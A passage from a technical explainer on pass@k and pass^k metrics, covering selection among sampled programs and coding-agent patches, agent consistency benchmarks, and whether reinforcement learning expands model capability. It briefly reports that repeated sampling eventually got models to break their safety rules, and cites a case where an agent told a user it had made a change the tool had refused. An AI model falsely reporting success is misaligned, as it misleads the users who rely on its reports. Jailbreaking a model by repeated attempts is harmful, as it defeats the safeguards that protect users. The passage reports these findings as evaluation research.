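where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. A curve that passes through 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250 has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% at five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. If the trend continued, coverage would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts, so ten times the cost would add 14 points. The fit is only approximate, and was clearly poor in at least one case.

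### Why coverage rises so slowly

Pass@k rises slowly even though the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% of them unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow rise to problems with very small success rates.

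A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems left unsolved after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1).

After 10 attempts per problem, 9.1% of problems remain unsolved. This falls to 1.0% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about ten, which is much slower than exponential decay. The easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, and those that remain have lower and lower success rates.

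Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large k, the negative logarithm of pass@k shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. A small b means many problems have tiny success rates, so pass@k rises slowly as k grows.

They checked the explanation on 128 maths problems and on attempts to make models break their safety rules. In both sets, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average fell much more slowly. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke its rules for every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of near-impossible prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than the usual curve, as the theory predicts. They did not test code, but the argument applies to any independent attempts that either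 pass or fail.

This makes selection harder as k grows. Most of the problems that the last few hundred attempts add to coverage have one right program among hundreds of wrong ones, and a method that selects by agreement will reject that program. Brown and colleagues saw this on maths problems, which have no tests to run. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selection method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

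### Choosing among coding agents' patches

Recent coding agents show the same gap. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) generates eight patches per SWE-bench Verified problem and reuses them for every selection method, so the scores differ only because of which patch each method chooses. It also judges the patches with the hidden tests, but calls this "not a deployable selection rule".

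In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues ran an agent using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, eight times on each of the 500 problems. Each run produced a patch and some tests. The system then ran the tests from all eight runs on every patch and used the results to choose one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) drew 16 patches per problem from two other open models. One of its selection methods used a classifier, a model that judges whether a patch is correct.

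| Model | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, chosen by shared tests | 8 | 66.8–68.6% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, chosen by classifier | 16 | 22.6% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, chosen by classifier | 16 | 39.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% |

In each row, selection closes between 40% and 55% of the gap. For Qwen3.5-27B, all eight runs solved 234 of the problems and none solved 92, so the choice of patch mattered only for the other 174. The system chose a passing patch for 142 of these, or 82%, compared with about 60% for a random pick.

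The system solved 376 problems when runs shared their tests, but only 346 when it judged each patch by the tests from its own run. If a patch is based on a misreading of the bug, tests from the same run will probably accept it, but tests from other runs may catch the mistake. They won't if most runs make the same mistake, and *EGSS* (2026) warns that several attempts often converge on a plausible but wrong fix.

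A better judge can make a large difference with the same patches. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model reads each patch and predicts a test report without running the tests. Choosing among eight attempts this way raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier judges reached 59.4% and 59.6%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used open-source judges with 32 attempts per problem and reports gains of 4.5 points for its largest model and up to 7.9 for smaller ones, but the scores were still well below pass@32.

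### When wrong programs pass

Even a user who has tests may not benefit from more attempts if wrong programs can pass them. Suppose a system makes k attempts and submits the first that passes its tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that gives the chance of submitting a right program:

(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k].

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes, whether right or wrong. The part in square brackets, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as k grows. The share of passing programs that are right is a/s. More attempts don't change this share, so accuracy can't rise above it.

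Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. On an easier problem, 20% of attempts are correct, so s is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.2/0.24, or 83%. On a harder problem, 1% of attempts are correct, so s is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595 and the ceiling is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%.

| Attempts | Easier: any right | Easier: right one submitted | Harder: any right | Harder: right one submitted |
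|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 17% |

Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, coverage of the harder problem rises by 37 points but accuracy stays the same. More attempts also make the user more likely to receive a wrong program. With one attempt at the harder problem, the program fails the tests 94% of the time, so the user knows that the search has failed. After 100 attempts, a program almost always passes, and five times out of six it is wrong.

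Extra attempts can lower a user's score if a wrong submission loses as many points as a right one earns. Suppose half of the user's problems are like the easier one and half are like the harder one, and each submission earns one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. The average score peaks at 0.17 points per problem with seven attempts and falls to almost zero at 100 attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They drew 200 attempts per HumanEval problem from several models, used the original tests to choose a program, and used the stricter HumanEval+ tests to judge whether it was correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Programs that passed late in the search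 were also more often wrong. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the later attempts were mostly at hard problems.

Stroebl and colleagues summarise the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests let through a quarter of the wrong programs. Under Iyengar's formula, these figures imply that unlimited attempts would raise accuracy from 56% to 72%, although coverage would approach 100%.

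A weak model therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. For some of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. A larger share of strong models' passing programs are correct because strong models write fewer wrong programs. This holds even though their wrong programs are more likely to pass tests, as the HumanEval+ results suggested and Iyengar found on three code benchmarks.

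Better tests raise the limit on what search can achieve, but repeating a weak check may not. Iyengar found that, for a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges marked the answer correct. A majority vote would accept all of these answers.

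## What pass@k shows about consistency

Two systems with the same pass@1 can differ greatly over repeated attempts. Suppose a steady system always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, while an erratic system has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The table shows pass@k alongside pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over problems.

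| System and score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, pass@k | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady, pass^k | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erratic, pass@k | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Erratic, pass^k | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

### Where pass^k comes from

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. They considered pass@k suitable for code, where unit tests can identify a successful attempt, and proposed pass^k for work that an agent has to get right every time.

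GPT-4o, the best agent tested, succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass^k for that problem is p^k. The estimate from n attempts with c successes is

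C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. It is unbiased for the same reason as the pass@k estimator: any k attempts chosen in advance all succeed with probability p^k. For the running example, it gives these results:

| Tier | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile (8 of 10) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Partial pass (6 of 10) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
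| Full pass (2 of 10) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Compile@5 for the same ten attempts is 1.00, although the estimated chance that five attempts all compile is only 22%.

### What two attempts show

With two attempts, pass@k and pass^k contain the same information once pass@1 is known. For one problem,

[1 − (1 − p)²] + p² = 2p,

and averaging over problems gives

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1.

Counting successes gives the same result. If one of two attempts succeeds, "at least one succeeded" is true and "both succeeded" is false. If both succeed, both statements are true. So the number of true statements equals the number of successes, which averages 2p. The estimates of the two probabilities also add up to exactly twice the pass@1 estimate. For full passes in the running example, they are 17/45 and 1/45, which add up to 0.4, and pass@1 is 0.2.

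For a given pass@1, every point added to pass@2 is therefore a point taken from pass^2. The division between them depends on how much success rates vary from problem to problem. If τ² is the variance of p across problems, then

pass^2 = (pass@1)² + τ²,

pass@2 = 2 × pass@1 − (pass@1)² − τ².

The variance is 0.25 for the steady system, the largest possible with a pass@1 of 0.5, and zero for the erratic one.

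With more attempts, a single pass@k score no longer determines pass^k, but the whole curve up to k does. For three attempts,

pass^3 = 3 × pass@1 − 3 × pass@2 + pass@3.

For the erratic system, this is 1.5 − 2.25 + 0.875 = 0.125. At k = 10, the corresponding formula multiplies one of the scores, and any rounding error in it, by 252, so it is better to calculate pass^k directly from the attempts.

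At larger k, one system can also beat another on both pass@k and pass^k when their pass@1 is the same. Suppose the first system has a 40% chance of solving each of four fifths of the problems and a 90% chance of solving each of the rest, while the second has a 60% chance on four fifths and a 10% chance on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and their chances vary across problems with the same variance. But the first system has a higher pass@3 (83% against 80%) and a higher pass^3 (20% against 17%).

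### Eight successes in ten attempts

Estimates of pass^k can be very unreliable for a single problem. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts, only one contains no failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in formula, which treats the observed success rate as the true one, gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

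Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten attempts are too few to estimate that chance so precisely. With n = 10 and k = 8, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 has only four possible values: 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer. If the true success rate is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 16.8%. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard error is 30 percentage points.

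The plug-in formula averages 28.7% in the same situation, almost 12 points too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this happens because p^k curves upwards. Nine successes raise the plug-in estimate to 43%, while seven lower it only to 6%, so the errors don't cancel out. The formula's standard error in this example is 29 points, almost as large as the unbiased estimator's. For pass@k, the plug-in formula instead gives scores that are too low.

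Averaging over problems removes most of the noise but none of the bias. With 500 problems like this one, the standard error of either average would be about 1.3 points, but the plug-in average would still be almost 12 points too high. As with pass@k, the score has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because raising the overall pass@1 of 0.5 to the tenth power would give 0.001 for both the steady and the erratic system.

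Agarwal and colleagues also ran a real customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. On one task, checking whether a customer could get a refund, the agent succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, but its pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. The agent failed only once or twice per combination, but a single failure in 16 attempts lowers pass^8 from 1 to 0.5, because half of all groups of eight include it. Fifteen successes in 16 could come from an agent whose true success rate is anywhere from 70% to over 99%.

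### Coding agents run three times

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks. The agents answered questions about a codebase, wrote tests for it or refactored it (improved its structure without changing what it does). An attempt passed only if a language model judged that it met every mandatory item on a checklist. Tests and refactored code also had to pass automatic checks. A pass is therefore different from a full pass on a test suite, and the 124 questions had no tests to run.

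The paper shows pass@3 in a chart, and the ranges below are calculated from pass@1 and pass^3. If d is pass@1 minus pass^3, pass@3 must be between pass^3 + 1.5d and pass^3 + 3d. It is at the lower end if every task with mixed results passed twice, and at the upper end if each passed once.

| Model and scaffold | pass@3, possible range | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 51–72% | 43.5% | 29.2% |
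| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 48–67% | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 43–56% | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 41–59% | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 40–66% | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 31–48% | 25.2% | 13.9% |

Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. Even so, the agents were far from having the same chance of success at every task. If GPT-5.4 with Codex had, its pass^3 would have been 8%. If it had always solved some tasks and never the others, its pass^3 would have been 43.5%. Its actual score is somewhat closer to 43.5%.

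Pass^3 also shows differences that are less clear from pass@1. Sonnet 4.6 was only three points behind Opus 4.6 on pass@1, but it passed all three attempts on 41 tasks, compared with 65 for Opus. GPT-5.4 scored 5.5 points higher on pass@1 with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. The number of tasks it passed all three times rose only from 82 to 83, so Codex mostly raised its success rate on tasks it still sometimes failed.

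Other failures were consistent. In one refactoring task, an agent had to make a program load a module once and reuse it. Sonnet's code ran the module again every time it was used, and so failed the same hidden test in all three attempts.

A small part of the inconsistency may come from the grading. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model mark the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the checklist items. With about ten items per question, inconsistent verdicts would affect at most about 8% of answers.

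### Consistency on short functions

Models are much more consistent on easier code. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports results from five attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. GPT-5.4 had a pass@1 of 93.9%. It solved 159 problems at least once and 145 all five times. GPT-5.6-sol had a slightly lower pass@1 of 93.3%, but solved 152 problems all five times.

High consistency can simply mean that a model repeats itself. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.9% of the problems in all five attempts, almost the same as its pass@1 of 94.2%, but on 122 problems its five programs were identical. The researchers had not verified the settings behind the Claude results, so they advise caution about this result.

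Deliberately lowering the temperature can have the same effect. In the earlier example with two problems and a choice between a right and a wrong method, a temperature of 0.2 gives a pass^10 of 43%, compared with 3% at 0.8. On pass@100, the higher temperature scores better.

### Twenty attempts at business tasks

The largest differences in consistency appear in tasks other than coding. Thinkingbox-Bench, the main benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, has 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to software. Agents talk to a simulated user and change records in a database, and the harness checks the final state. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

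| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |

GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 are real examples of the steady and erratic systems, respectively. Their pass@1 scores are less than a point apart. Astra got the same result on every attempt for three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi had mixed results on four fifths of them. The standard errors in the paper imply a pass^2 of about 55% for Astra and 44% for Kimi. The rule for two attempts then gives pass@2 scores of about 62% for Astra and 70% for Kimi.

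The paper gives Kimi a pass^20 of 17.6%, higher than the 13.4% in the table, because it calculates Kimi's figure with the plug-in formula. With exactly 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved all 20 times. The paper's pass^20 for Opus, 47.5%, equals that share, so the two published figures appear to come from different estimators. This makes the gap between the models look smaller than it is.

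The plug-in formula was chosen because, when k = 20, the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with at least one failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Estimating pass^5 from the same 20 attempts would reduce this problem without adding bias.

Pass^20 is also very sensitive to faults in the harness. The researchers count attempts that end in system errors as failures. If such errors affected one attempt in 200, a model that could always do a task would still fail at least one of its 20 attempts about 10% of the time. False negatives therefore matter more for pass^k as k grows, just as false positives do for pass@k.

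### Consistency at the lower tiers

None of these studies reports pass^k for compiling, but the SolContractEval results give a range for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made five attempts at each of 124 contracts. Its code compiled in 530 of the 620 attempts, and at least once for 120 contracts. Depending on how the successes were distributed, all five attempts compiled for between 50 and 102 contracts (40% to 82%). For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives between 0 and 77 contracts (62%). The two models' similar compile@5 scores therefore show little about how consistently each model's code compiles.

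For partial passes, the closest evidence comes from a benchmark that is mostly outside code. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a pass if it scores more than 75% on a combination of completing the task, following safety rules and recovering from errors. On 161 tasks involving services such as scheduling or data retrieval, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed at least once in three attempts on 80.8% of tasks. Claude passed all three times on 70.8%, compared with 55.9% for Gemini. Models can still differ in consistency, then, when a pass doesn't require a perfect score.

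### When consistency matters in use

Researchers often present pass^k as the score that matters for real use. Agarwal and colleagues describe the gap between pass@k and pass^k as the difference between working in a demonstration and working in production. Whether this is right depends on who notices a failure and whether the same task comes up again.

The erratic system is better if reliable tests catch failures and another attempt takes little compute. With up to ten attempts per problem, stopping at the first success, it solves 99.9% of problems and needs two attempts on average. The steady system solves only half and averages 5.5 attempts, because it uses all ten on every problem it can't solve. Ranking the two by pass^10 would wrongly put the steady system first in this setting. As the evidence on search showed, the erratic system's advantage depends on tests that reject wrong programs.

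If nobody checks the results and every task is new, the two systems are equally good. Both get about 500 right out of 1,000 different tasks attempted once each, and both have about a 0.4% (0.5⁸) chance of succeeding on all of eight randomly chosen tasks. Agarwal and colleagues' example of eight users in a row would match pass^8 only if all eight made the same request. Pass@1 is the right measure for one attempt at each of many different tasks.

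Consistency becomes valuable when the same task recurs, as with a nightly software update or a common customer request. The steady system still fails as often as the erratic one, but always on the same tasks. A company could try each task once, automate those that succeeded and give the others to people. The chance that an automated task succeeds the next time is

pass^2 / pass@1,

which is 100% for the steady system and 50% for the erratic one. The Thinkingbox-Bench scores put it at about 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 77% for Kimi-K3.

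*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, uses a similar ratio, pass^3 divided by pass@1, as its consistency score. This is the chance that two more attempts at a problem succeed after one has succeeded. A system that always solved one problem in a hundred and never solved the others would score perfectly, so the score is useful only alongside pass@1.

The case for pass^k is stronger when failures are hard to notice, because a user who believes the agent succeeded has no reason to try again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent called at least one tool meant to change records, whether or not the call worked, and ended the conversation normally without asking anything further. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. In one case, an employee asked for permission to edit data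 that he could only view. The tool returned an error saying that he already had access, but the agent told him it had made the change.

pass^k counts every failure equally, whether the agent leaves a ticket open or refunds the wrong customer. Passing all k trials also doesn't guarantee future success, because a system with an 86% success rate still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

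### Reworded requests, faults and new problems

Repeated attempts with the same prompt measure only how much results vary when the request stays the same. At temperature zero, a system could solve a problem 20 times out of 20, then fail every time after someone rephrased the request. Even a small change can matter, such as using a different agent name in the instructions, which Jiang and colleagues tested.

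Conversational benchmarks vary the wording somewhat. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated customer's to one, so much of the variation came from the customer. Thinkingbox-Bench repeats the user's opening message exactly but generates new replies after that. A coding benchmark that gives the agent the same text each time tests even less variation in wording.

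AgentWorld varies the user's personality while keeping the task the same. In single runs of a payment task, the agent took three steps with an impatient user and all 15 allowed steps with an anxious one. In 16 further runs with each personality, it completed the payment every time. For this one task and one agent, the user's personality changed the conversation but not the result.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises τ-bench for testing consistency without altering the inputs or introducing faults. In a Claw-Eval experiment, Ye and colleagues randomly made the services that agents relied on fail or respond slowly. As the share of disrupted calls rose from zero to 60%, pass^3 fell by up to 24 points while pass@3 barely changed.

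Ye and colleagues conclude that faults mainly reduce agents' consistency rather than their best performance, but a general fall in success rates would produce the same pattern. If the chance of success on every task fell from 90% to 80%, pass@3 would fall only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 would fall from 73% to 51%. The experiment does show that a pass^k score measured under perfect conditions can be much higher than the score under real ones.

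The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's pass^20 runs from 43% to 52%, but it applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, so performance on other problems is more uncertain. Even within the benchmark, Opus's pass@1 ranged from 50% on hotel bookings to 81% on retail tasks, so twenty successes at one task don't show how often the model would succeed at another.

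## Whether pass@k measures what a model is capable of

Kimi-K3 solved far more of the Thinkingbox tasks in 20 attempts than in one. It is tempting to treat the score for 20 attempts as what the model can do and the score for one as what it usually does. With a large enough k, pass@k would then mark the limit of a model's ability. The argument has three steps:

1. If a model solves a problem even once in many attempts, the problem is within its ability.
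2. If it never solves the problem, the problem is beyond its ability.
3. Training that raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k therefore adds no new ability. It only makes solutions that the model could already produce more frequent.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this argument to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which many researchers believed taught models new ways to reason. They compared models before this training (the base models) and after it, drawing up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

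On mathematics, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models improved faster as k grew and overtook them, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

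Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training keeps a model within the limits of its base model. But they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, consistently raised the pass@k curve. So pass@k can reflect new ability.

The loss of coverage was small at first and grew with training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

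| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model had lost about seven problems at k = 256 after 150 steps, and about 43 after 450 steps. But three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six did on a second set, MATH500, though no lead was larger than 1.2 points.

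### The results on code

For code, Yue and colleagues tested two models. They evaluated CodeR1-Zero, which was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 LiveCodeBench problems. They tested the larger DeepCoder-14B only on LiveCodeBench because of the compute required. Both started from models already trained to follow instructions or to reason, so "base model" here means the version just before reinforcement learning.

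They describe the code curves as highly consistent with the mathematics results but give no scores for them in the text. They do list which problems each version of CodeR1-Zero solved in one stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 in common, so the trained model failed four problems that the starting model had solved and solved one that it had not. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the list is weak evidence that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

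### Lucky answers

The first step of the argument assumes that a success reflects ability. In mathematics, graders usually check only the final answer, and a model can guess it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that printed random numbers in this range would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of printing the correct answer to any given problem within 1,024 attempts.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*. The base model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers.

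Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that luck explains the base models' lead.

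Guessing is much harder in code because a program has to give the right output on every test. With ten tests and 30 equally likely answers to each, a random guesser would pass all ten about once in 590 trillion attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore consider pass@k a reliable measure of a model's limits on code. The greater danger with code is that a wrong program passes a weak test suite.

### Checking the reasoning

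One proposed remedy for lucky answers is to count an attempt only if its reasoning is also sound. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this score CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the ordinary pass@k estimator, but c counts only attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. A language model judges the reasoning several times, and the main version of the score uses the majority verdict.

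One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half use unsound reasoning, which gives it 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and unsound ones 0.35 below, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. This works only if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge may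 not always hold.

Their experimental result depends on how well the judge detects bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this by changing one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and leaving the final answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges accepted 93% and 98% of the solutions both before and after the change. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference.

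Adding the reasoning check lowered pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 points for a newer one.

The judge may still have been right to reject many of the base model's solutions in the original study, since a single wrong number is a small fault and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand. But Taşaltı and colleagues show that the judge's approval is poor evidence of sound reasoning. Both studies cover only mathematics. For code, stronger tests address the same problem more directly, because the program contains the method.

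### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only problems that a model solves reasonably often. Their score, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that the model solves on at least a fraction τ of attempts. For the three HumanEval problems on which Codex's success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, Cover@0.2 is one third and Cover@0.1 is two thirds. All three count only if τ is 0.005 or lower.

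They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this score over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 10, thresholds below 26% have 95% of the weight, and at k = 256, thresholds below 1.2% do. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which p is above zero.

On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model had the highest pass@k at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model solved an average of 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 22.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For problems solved at least four fifths of the time, the averages were 1.1% and 12.0%.

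Requiring a minimum success rate excludes lucky guesses only if that minimum is higher than the rate of correct guesses, which is 3.3% when there are 30 equally likely answers. Yue and colleagues agree that training makes successes more frequent, so a higher Cover@0.2 after training doesn't contradict their claim that it also makes the model lose rare solutions. Cover@0.2 is useful to someone who doubts that such rare solutions should count as an ability.

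### Problems that a model never solves

The second step of the argument treats a problem with no successes as impossible for the model. A finite number of attempts can't establish this. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

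| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.29% |

If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, about 28 of them would, on average, still be unsolved after 128 attempts each. So when a trained model in Yue and colleagues' study no longer solves a problem in 128 attempts, its correct solutions may have become rarer without disappearing. At the largest k on each curve, Yue and colleagues drew exactly k attempts per problem, so each problem contributed only a 0 or a 1 to the score.

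Increasing the number of attempts doesn't reveal a natural limit to what a model can solve. Under plain sampling, a language model gives every token some probability, so it has a tiny chance of writing any program that fits within its length limit. With enough attempts, pass@k would approach 100% on every solvable problem. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling, a common setting that restricts each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This can make a program impossible to generate, but that limit comes from the setting as well as the model.

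They accept that an astronomically large k would make the measure meaningless, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic. Their finding therefore compares what two models can do within a particular number of attempts. This is useful, but it doesn't separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't.

### Training that raises pass@k

The third step is the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent. The clearest counterexample comes from Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. A model that had no full passes in 128 attempts per puzzle eventually solved nearly all of them, after early training that rewarded partial passes. By the calculation above, the model's initial success rate on each puzzle could still have been as high as about 2%, but a developer who took pass@128 as the model's limit would have expected no progress.

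Wen and colleagues describe two other cases with different training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained models on mathematics and code and reported significantly higher pass@k for k up to 1,024, including a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench. ProRL, which trained for longer, found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of pass@k. Longer training alone therefore does not reliably fix the loss, and it made the loss worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

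*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how a model can lose solutions it already had. Training often uses groups of eight attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no success and give it nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make its output less varied, which can eliminate the rare solution before training has reinforced it.

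Zhou's remedy first draws eight attempts from the base model. If none succeeds, training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. Over three training runs on mathematics, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary training. Zhou notes that the method preserves existing solutions but does not discover new ones. Still, the improvement suggests that the loss of coverage is partly an avoidable side effect.

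Recent work on code found gains at large k even from ordinary training. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on MBPP, CodeContests and TACO. They compared four rewards:

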